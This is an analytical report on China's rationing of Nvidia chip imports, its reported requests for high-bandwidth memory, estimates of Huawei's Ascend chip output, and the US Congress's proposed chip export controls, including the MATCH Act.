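Chinese officials have held back purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to allow and Chinese companies wanted to make, yet they reportedly asked Washington for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The most likely reason is that imported chips compete with Huawei's, while imported memory would let Huawei make more of its own chips. Security fears probably matter too. But Beijing has let in some Nvidia chips for training models since mid-2026, so it is rationing them. If the Chinese memory maker CXMT learns to produce enough HBM, Beijing may limit foreign memory in the same way.

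### Approvals in Washington, limits in Beijing

In July 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. Semafor reported that Nvidia and AMD had promised the US government 15% of their revenue from Chinese chip sales. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "backdoors", hidden features that would let an outsider track a chip or shut it down. Nvidia said the chip had none.

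In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported the HBM request the same month, so Beijing was apparently pursuing both policies at once. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large internet companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

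The H200 is a much better chip than the H20, but Beijing responded similarly. President Donald Trump cleared it for sale to China in December 2025, and Washington later approved about ten Chinese buyers. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they must pass through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff on them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). By May 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing from the arrangement, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, did not know whether China would let any chips in. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that the number shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

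Chinese officials had by then begun to relent. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) describes a report that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of the chips, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Each company had to say how many it needed and why. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each over the summer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

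| Date | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Washington agrees to allow H20 sales | Official |
| July 2025 | China's internet regulator summons Nvidia | Official |
| August 2025 | Chinese officials discourage H20 purchases | Reported |
| November 2025 | China bars foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres | Reported |
| January 2026 | Washington opens H200 sales to case-by-case review | Official |
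| July 2026 | Beijing offers companies limited H200 purchases | Reported |
| September 2026 | Beijing tells companies it will approve the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker chip | Reported |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China | Company statement |

Almost everything known about Beijing's limits comes from unnamed sources. When journalists asked about the H200 in July, the Chinese embassy in Washington said only that China favours cooperation and opposes the "weaponisation" of technology and trade. Neither the industry ministry nor the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, responded to Reuters' questions in November.

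AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. At roughly one H100-equivalent each, these chips would have more than half the computing power of all the AI chips China is likely to make in 2026.

The figure of 600,000 chips may be too high. At an assumed $25,000 each, they would have cost $15 billion, but Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200-generation products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would pay for about 96,000 chips, which would still be a lot of computing power to leave unused in a warehouse. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales elsewhere, or the sources may have counted chips that buyers had ordered but not received.

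On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips and had no plans to resume. She did not explain why.

### Why memory might be more welcome than chips

The main explanation for Beijing's behaviour rests on three premises:

1. Imported AI chips take customers from Chinese designers.
2. Imported memory and tools let those designers make more chips.
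3. Beijing would rather build a domestic industry than have more computing power now.

If all three are true, it makes sense for Beijing to seek inputs and limit finished chips.

Chinese companies want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a chip for desktop workstations, at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million in total, though Nvidia told partners they might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for.

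At the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is at least 750,000 yuan a chip, compared with about 250,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The H200 does only about twice as much arithmetic as the 950DT and has 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, so buyers must also be paying for Nvidia's software and its record in training.

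Few purchases of Nvidia chips would take sales from Huawei in 2026, because Huawei cannot make enough chips for the customers it has. But imports would make it harder for Chinese designers to keep raising prices, and would give programmers less reason to move from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN. The damage to CANN could last longer than the pressure on prices, because CANN needs demanding users to find its faults.

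American supporters of the sales have made this argument too. Jensen Huang has said that the sales keep Chinese customers reliant on US technology. In July 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to it. If officials in Beijing believe either man, they have a good reason to block the chips.

The premise about inputs holds for memory, because memory limits Huawei's output. It is weaker for lithography machines and design software, since more of either would add little to the number of AI chips China makes this year.

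Beijing might get more AI chips from the same amount of memory by importing the memory instead of Nvidia's H200. Each H200 contains six stacks of HBM3E. Huawei's 950DT takes four, so the same six stacks would be enough for one and a half chips, or about 1.2 if a fifth of the packages failed.

| From six stacks of HBM3E | One H200 | 1.2 Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (H100-equivalents) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
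| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Revenue from the chips goes to | Nvidia | Huawei |

If China bought memory instead of Nvidia chips, it would lose 40% of the arithmetic performance but no memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating replies. Huawei would earn about 300,000 yuan and get more practice in design, packaging and software. Beijing could therefore prefer memory to Nvidia chips even if it cared a good deal about computing power.

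The chips in Hong Kong are the best evidence that Beijing will sacrifice computing power to help its domestic chip industry. Chinese labs are short of computing power, and officials could have eased the shortage by approving the imports.

The summer's approvals suggest otherwise. Beijing reportedly wanted companies to train models on H200s and run them on Chinese chips, which can run models well but not yet train them well. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) called this a "middle-ground solution" to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck". Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, said domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

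Beijing also seems less concerned about Nvidia chips outside the mainland. In August, Washington was understood to have allowed each approved company up to 100,000 H200s, but most of the chips had to stay abroad (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). When Washington restricted the rental of foreign computing power in November, Beijing demanded that it drop the rule. Most of the affected chips are Nvidia's, and Chinese labs can train on them in Malaysia without installing American hardware in Chinese data centres.

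Beijing therefore appears willing to give up some computing power, but only up to a point, to guarantee Chinese chip designers a market at home.

The conclusion that Beijing "seeks inputs" has the weakest evidence. The only reported request for HBM dates from August 2025, when the best Nvidia chip on offer was the H20. Beijing's preferences may have changed since Washington offered the H200.

### Security, bargaining and divided interests

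Chinese officials have publicly given security as their reason for discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips. When the internet regulator summoned Nvidia, it pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. H200s also pass through the United States on their way to China, which gives a suspicious buyer another reason to worry. Security also explains the preference for memory, because a memory stack would be a much worse place to hide a tracker or a remote switch.

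But the limits don't closely match the security risk. Officials have approved H200s for the companies that train China's leading models, where a working backdoor could do serious harm. In October 2026, a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s, according to procurement records cited in *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). A single purchase is weak evidence about national policy, but a security rule ought to stop this kind of buyer first.

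A different security concern is that Washington could cut off the supply of Nvidia chips again, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. That is a sensible reason not to build an industry around Nvidia, but it applies even more to memory, because Nvidia chips already in data centres would keep working after a cut-off, while Huawei needs new memory for every 950DT it makes.

Beijing might also be refusing chips to improve its bargaining position. A buyer who seems not to need the H200 can hold out for something better, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or looser restrictions on memory. Lutnick's account of the talks, in which Washington offered chips and China raised concerns, is consistent with this.

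If Beijing discouraged purchases in order to win better chips, the plan has not worked so far. On 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and added that "we don't mind if none go", according to AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026). If he does not mind, refusing the chips gives Beijing little leverage. Trump also said the two sides were discussing an agreement, but gave no details. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network that China needs to stop "this spiral of additional export controls", which is a more defensive aim than winning better chips.

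Much of the apparent contradiction could also come from different groups wanting different things. ByteDance wants the best chips it can get, and the planning agency wants Chinese suppliers to grow. The conflict between companies and the state is well documented, because companies keep ordering chips that officials discourage. There is less evidence of conflict inside the government. Trade negotiators reportedly raised the issue of HBM, while the internet regulator and the economic ministries are limiting purchases of Nvidia chips. These offices may be carrying out one strategy, or each may be doing its own job.

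American policy may be bringing Chinese companies closer to the state's position on buying Nvidia chips. Radar Digital's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance shift to Chinese chips* reports that Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia-related budget to Chinese chips, and attributes the change to US restrictions. It also reports that Chinese companies are turning to desktop chips to train models.

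Finally, Beijing may want both memory and chips, but on its own terms. Its oldest official demand is that Washington end the controls altogether, on memory and chips alike. Chinese officials could then decide how many Nvidia chips to admit and who should get them. This explanation fits the events of 2026 better than a simple preference for inputs does, especially the case of the RTX Pro 5500. *China may let Alibaba, ByteDance buy Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Beijing told some companies it planned to approve purchases of the chip. It is weaker than the H200 and so competes more directly with Chinese chips. A government intent only on protecting Huawei would have kept it out, so the planned approval fits better with a shortage of computing power.

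### The policies behind the preference

China's support for domestic chipmakers is much older than the dispute over Nvidia. The main state chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Its investors include the finance ministry and state-owned banks. It buys stakes in companies that make chips, materials and equipment, which can help them build factories but can't make anyone buy their products.

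Procurement rules are meant to give Chinese chipmakers customers. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Officials ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and said they would decide case by case on projects further along. At least one project, in a north-western province, stopped before construction began. The Reuters story, published by Free Malaysia Today as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), also reported that AI data centres have attracted more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021 and that most data centres in China have received some.

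The rule could therefore cover much of the market, but Reuters' sources did not say which agency had issued it or whether it applied nationwide. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the ban as in force but describes it as reported.

By June 2026, the state planning agency was drafting a larger plan for a national network of AI data centres, which would cost about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. State telecom companies would run most of the network, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology.

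If half the plan's money went on AI chips and Chinese designers received 80% of that, they would earn about 160 billion yuan a year, roughly twice what Huawei expects from AI chips in 2026. A chipmaker that expects such demand can justify new production lines before it has orders for their output. But the money can't buy chips that Chinese factories can't make, so the plan would also make the memory shortage more costly.

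Chip factories face similar pressure to buy Chinese machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government required half the equipment for new capacity to be Chinese, though it had not published the rule. Reuters also reported that officials relaxed the rule for advanced production lines, where Chinese machines were not yet good enough.

That exception resembles how officials treat the H200. In both cases they push buyers towards Chinese products where they exist and allow imports where they don't. By the same reasoning, they should welcome foreign HBM in 2026, because CXMT makes so little of it.

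### Could Beijing turn against foreign memory?

Imported memory helps Huawei make more chips only while memory supply limits its output. Suppose, hypothetically, that Huawei has enough logic dies for 1 million 950DTs, which need 4 million stacks. If CXMT can supply 1 million stacks, importing another 3 million would raise production from 250,000 chips to 1 million. If CXMT can supply all 4 million, imports would replace Chinese stacks without adding any chips.

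Huawei might still want the foreign stacks. At current yields, CXMT's HBM costs far more to make than SK Hynix's and is probably slower. CXMT would then be in the same position as Huawei is with Nvidia, trying to sell a worse product to customers who would rather import. CXMT also needs orders to improve its yield. Officials who want a domestic supplier would have a reason to step in, perhaps even before CXMT could meet all of Huawei's needs.

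Beijing has also restricted purchases of ordinary memory. In May 2023 China's internet regulator said that Micron's products had failed a security review, and it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them. Those operators could turn to Samsung, SK Hynix or Chinese suppliers, so the ban did China little harm. A ban on foreign HBM would do much more harm today, because the only large suppliers are Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix.

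CXMT is unlikely to reach that point soon. Its planned expansion runs through 2028, and its foreign rivals are already moving to the next generation, HBM4. Beijing could also protect CXMT without shutting out foreign memory, for example by reserving HBM3 and HBM3E orders for Chinese suppliers while still allowing imports of HBM4. It now takes a similar approach to AI chips, steering companies towards Chinese ones for running models while letting them buy some Nvidia H200s for training.

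## What would change if Washington granted or refused these requests?

Of these concessions, memory would help Huawei most in the short term. A million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would let it make about 200,000 more Ascend 950DTs, which together have the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Finished Nvidia chips could add the same computing power sooner, while new lithography machines or design software would add little for a year or more. Congress is moving towards tighter controls through an annual defence bill, whose text came out on 8 December 2026. Analysts disagree about whether controls slow China's chip industry or push it to become self-reliant faster.

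### A million stacks of memory

Suppose Washington let Huawei buy one million stacks of 24 gigabytes each. Epoch AI's figures for the 950DT, together with the earlier estimate of 50 working logic dies per wafer, give this result:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the memory could fill | 1,000,000 ÷ 4 | 250,000 |
| Chips that work after packaging | 250,000 × 80% | 200,000 |
| Computing power | 200,000 × 0.5 | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
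| Logic dies needed | 250,000 × 2 | 500,000 |
| SMIC wafers needed | 500,000 ÷ 50 | 10,000 |

This would add about 11% to Huawei's total output for 2026 and nearly double what it can make with Chinese HBM alone. SMIC could easily supply the logic dies, since 10,000 wafers are about five days of its estimated advanced production.

About 100,000 of Nvidia's H200s could do as much arithmetic per second as the 950DTs. The 950DTs would have two-thirds more total memory bandwidth, so on paper they would be better at generating replies.

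Huawei could turn foreign memory stacks into chips within a few months, because they would only need packaging and testing. But permission to buy memory would not increase the supply, and the three big suppliers are effectively sold out. A million stacks hold 24 million gigabytes. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia's 2026 chips contain about 1.7 billion gigabytes, roughly half the world's supply, so Huawei would need less than 1% of the total. It could probably outbid other buyers for that much, given the prices it now charges for the 950DT.

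A licence to buy only the older HBM2E would help little, because that memory does not suit the 950DT and Huawei is running out of Taiwanese logic dies for the 910C.

A million stacks would also matter less if China already made plenty of its own. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimated that Chinese companies could make about 7 million in 2026, enough for 600,000 chips with eight stacks each. At that level, the million would add only a seventh to domestic supply. But the estimate now looks too high, because only 20% to 30% of the newest stacks from CXMT, the main Chinese producer, reportedly work.

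Washington could stop issuing licences at any time but could not recover memory already shipped. China stocked up in December 2024, when Samsung shipped it 7 million stacks. The same number of 24-gigabyte stacks would be enough for 1.4 million of Huawei's 950DTs, nearly as many chips as the company's entire output in 2026. Samsung has little unsold memory now, so China could not easily stock up on that scale again. Even so, a licence for a fixed quantity would be much safer for Washington than one it planned to withdraw if relations worsened.

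### Ten times the domestic supply

In one Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories provide. This raises its output from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, which is only about 11% of what Nvidia might make that year. The memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price of $15 a gigabyte, and Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible. Licensed purchases of the same size would have the same effect on output.

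Huawei might not reach 11 million, because it could run out of logic dies. That much computing power equals about 22 million Ascend 950s, which would need 44 million logic dies. At 50 working dies per wafer, SMIC would have to process about 73,000 wafers a month, and more if any chips failed during packaging. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's total advanced capacity at 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. Better yields and Huawei's own factories would help, but Huawei would still have to divert wafers from phone processors or find many more lithography machines. A large memory concession would therefore make a later concession on lithography machines more valuable.

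### Lithography machines and repairs

New immersion machines would do little for Huawei's output while memory is the limit, because the Ascend 950 needs only about 6% of SMIC's advanced wafers. If memory became plentiful, a few machines could raise output substantially. In the earlier hypothetical example, one machine supported 1,800 finished wafers a month. Those wafers would hold enough working dies for about 540,000 Ascend 950s a year, as long as the factory had all its other equipment.

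A factory has to install a new machine, adjust it and match it to the rest of the production line, and the wafers then take months to process. EUV machines would take longer because SMIC would have to develop a new manufacturing process around them. They would also have a larger effect, since they would remove the main obstacle to denser transistors.

Once a machine is in China, foreign governments can stop it from working only by withholding repairs and parts, and it is unclear how well that would work. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at Chinese factories full-time to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. Some experts think the machines would be unusable within a year without these engineers.

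ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers are Chinese and hired locally, so the factories could hire them directly. Parts would be harder to replace. An immersion machine regularly needs new laser components, which come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, though a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply substitutes. If the machines failed, China would have no adequate replacements, and ChinaTalk thinks the country's advanced chipmaking could be set back for years.

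Losing part of SMIC's advanced output would hurt phone chips before AI chips. If poor maintenance halved that output, the Ascend 950 would still need only about 12% of what was left, and Beijing could tell SMIC to make Huawei's AI chips first. Lower yields would be a bigger problem, since the 950's large dies are already difficult to make.

### Design software and finished chips

Washington has already restored most sales of design software. It could go further by allowing sales to Huawei, or by lifting its controls on software for gate-all-around transistors. Neither step would increase chip production in 2027, because only later designs would benefit. If Washington later reimposed the restrictions, China would keep the designs its engineers had finished by then.

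Finished chips would help Chinese AI labs soonest. The labs could install H200s as fast as Nvidia delivered them, and their engineers already know Nvidia's software. Huawei would gain nothing and might lose customers.

Allowing sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would be a much larger concession. At 4-bit precision, 100,000 Blackwell B300s do as much arithmetic as 675,000 Ascend 950s. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, by Adamson, Khan and colleagues, argued that such sales would sharply reduce America's lead in computing power, partly because when chips are scarce, those sold to China are unavailable to American buyers. Chips have been scarce. According to IFP, Nvidia's Jensen Huang expected in March 2026 to sell at least $1 trillion worth of Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027 and still fall short of demand.

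As with memory, Washington can stop future sales but can't recover chips it has let go.

### The bills in Congress

Refusing China's requests would leave the current controls in place, but Congress may go further. The new text of the defence bill contains three measures on chips, which Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe:

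- Congress would gain power over exports of advanced chips. According to Chris McGuire, a former White House official, the bill would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.
- Companies would have to track their chips, to make smuggling harder.
- The Match Act would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment.

McGuire also reads the bill as requiring the Commerce Department to control remote access to AI chips, which would put the aim of the November 2026 rule into law. The House could vote within days of the text's release. H200 sales would still be possible case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

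Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the Match Act in the House in April 2026, and senators from both parties introduced a companion bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original version would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and named five Chinese chip companies in law. Allies would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before Washington applied its own to their companies. McGuire says the version in the defence bill is softer. It would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced machines that China can buy now.

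The original bill named the memory maker CXMT, and that could greatly affect Huawei. But a ban on new lithography machines might reduce China's output of ordinary memory more than its output of HBM. The SemiAnalysis estimates in the section on memory imply that CXMT processes about 350,000 DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2026. It expects to use 100,000 a month for HBM by the end of 2028. CXMT could therefore reach that target without new lithography machines by making less ordinary DRAM, though it would still need stacking equipment, better yields and repairs for its existing machines.

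A law would also be harder to trade away than a regulation. The Commerce Department could suspend its affiliates rule within weeks, but only Congress could repeal the Match Act. ChinaTalk compares the act to the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, which limited what American presidents could offer the Soviet Union in trade talks. A president could still weaken it by enforcing it loosely.

Some officials want that protection against President Donald Trump's own decisions. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) describes a New York Times report that supporters of tougher controls feared he might reverse the November restrictions or use them in bargaining. There is no evidence that he planned to do so.

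The Match Act could still fail or change. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called it too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The House text released later that day includes the act, but the Senate must still agree and the president must sign. If the act is left out, its supporters can try again in the new Congress in January. Senate Democrats announced that Chuck Schumer, their leader, helped introduce it, so the effort is unlikely to end with this bill.

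In July, Beijing denounced the plan to add the three measures to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If it retaliates by restricting mineral exports, American buyers will start from a weak position. IANS cites figures showing that US imports of the rare earths China restricted in April 2025 were still about 75% below their earlier level.

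### What the suppliers and their governments want

ASML has the most to lose from the MATCH Act. China provided 27% of its revenue in 2025, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to lobby against the bill in Washington in the second week of December. The Netherlands already blocks EUV sales to China, so its objection is mainly about who decides what ASML can export. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has likewise said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

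Washington has barred the American equipment makers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials from servicing advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so. ChinaTalk lists fairness to the American companies among the reasons for the bill.

Washington has tried before to force allies to follow its trade restrictions. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to keep working, and Washington withdrew the order within months. According to ChinaTalk, the comparison has limits because the Netherlands and Japan have already accepted some American rules on chip equipment, and negotiations have gone on for years.

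Samsung and SK Hynix have mixed interests. They no longer need to sell HBM to China, and their largest customer is Nvidia, Huawei's main rival. At $15 a gigabyte, a million stacks would bring in only $360 million. Tighter controls on CXMT's equipment would also hold back a growing competitor in ordinary DRAM.

Both Korean companies have factories in China, and Benson and Linafelter report that they rely on one-year waivers to import DUV machines. A countrywide ban could hurt those factories unless it exempted them. Judging by the companies' interests, South Korea's government therefore has reason to care more about their Chinese factories than about selling HBM to Huawei.

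Benson and Linafelter also warn of costs to memory buyers everywhere. CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC rely heavily on ASML machines. If the two companies could no longer get repairs or new equipment, they would make less memory during a worldwide shortage, and phone and server makers would pay more.

### Do controls slow China or speed up its self-reliance?

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the controls have backfired. Chinese factories had preferred foreign machines despite years of state spending, but the fear of being cut off gave them a reason to buy Chinese ones. The domestic share of chip equipment sales rose by ten percentage points in 2025. The controls also gave Chinese suppliers demanding customers, which subsidies had not.

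YMTC's case strongly supports this. The company began replacing American equipment in 2019, when no significant American control applied to it, and put more than 800 people on the project, including suppliers' staff. It was reacting to Washington's 2018 decision to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American chips.

Although Gregory Allen gives that example, he rejects the claim that controls generally speed China up. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, he grants that they made Chinese leaders and companies want self-reliance more. But the controls also took away foreign parts, training and advice that could have helped China achieve it. China's plans were already ambitious. A 2015 roadmap called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. China missed the first date, since Aishengna began building immersion machines only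 in 2026.

Allen also points to solar panels and electric cars, two industries China came to lead without American export controls, partly by learning from foreign companies. Tesla's Shanghai factory buys more than 95% of its parts locally, and its suppliers now serve its Chinese competitors. So selling freely to China does not reliably keep it dependent on foreign suppliers.

Supporters of controls, such as McGuire, can also point to Huawei's small output and CXMT's poor yields. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours controls, argues that even imperfect controls can delay China's progress.

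Critics answer that a delay can still backfire. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, controls have held up projects and forced companies to use worse technology, but they may leave America facing a stronger competitor. Chinese agencies, the article adds, now resist American products even when Washington allows them. Beijing's limits on the H200 support this point. Selling more to China may therefore no longer restore the old dependence, which weakens the case for concessions.

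ITIF, another Washington think tank, opposed broad controls on AI chips but supported joint controls with allies on advanced lithography (ITIF 2025). This distinction is reasonable because Chinese designers can replace many Nvidia chips with worse ones of their own, but China has no working substitute for an EUV machine.

### Why the evidence does not settle the dispute

To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would need to compare China today with a China that had never faced them. Each side has to guess what that China would look like.

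The domestic share of equipment sales was about 10–15% before the controls and 35% in 2025. The controls added five percentage points if the share would have reached 30% without them, or 20 points if it would have stayed at 15%. State spending, the AI boom and better Chinese machines also raised the share over those years, so the trend alone can't show how much the controls added.

The Chinese share of equipment sales can also rise simply because foreign companies sell less. Chinese factories stockpiled large numbers of foreign machines in 2023 and 2024 because they expected tighter rules. If foreign companies sold $40 billion worth of machines in one year and $25 billion the next, while Chinese companies sold $10 billion in both, the Chinese share would rise from 20% to 29%. Chinese equipment makers have grown, but some of the jump in their share in 2025 probably came from the end of this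 stockpiling.

Comparing industries does not isolate the effect of the controls either. China progressed quickly in solar panels, which faced no controls, but they are much easier to make than advanced chips. Companies that face no controls may also change their plans out of fear, as YMTC's project shows. Longer trends suggest that much of the change would have happened without the controls. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) found that Chinese research accounted for 1% of the science behind Chinese patents in 2000 and 26% in 2025. It overtook American research in 2021, a year before the main chip controls. But the study covers patents of every kind, so it is only indirect evidence about chips.

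Both sides may be right about different periods. The controls have very likely reduced the number of AI chips China can make in the 2020s, since Huawei has buyers for more chips but lacks the memory to make them. They have probably also made Chinese factories more willing to buy domestic machines, which could strengthen China's chip industry in the 2030s. In an article discussed in a Brookings commentary, former national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue that many decisions about chip exports depend on how soon one expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A few years' delay could be worth a stronger Chinese industry later if superintelligence is close, but the delay would matter much less if progress levels off.
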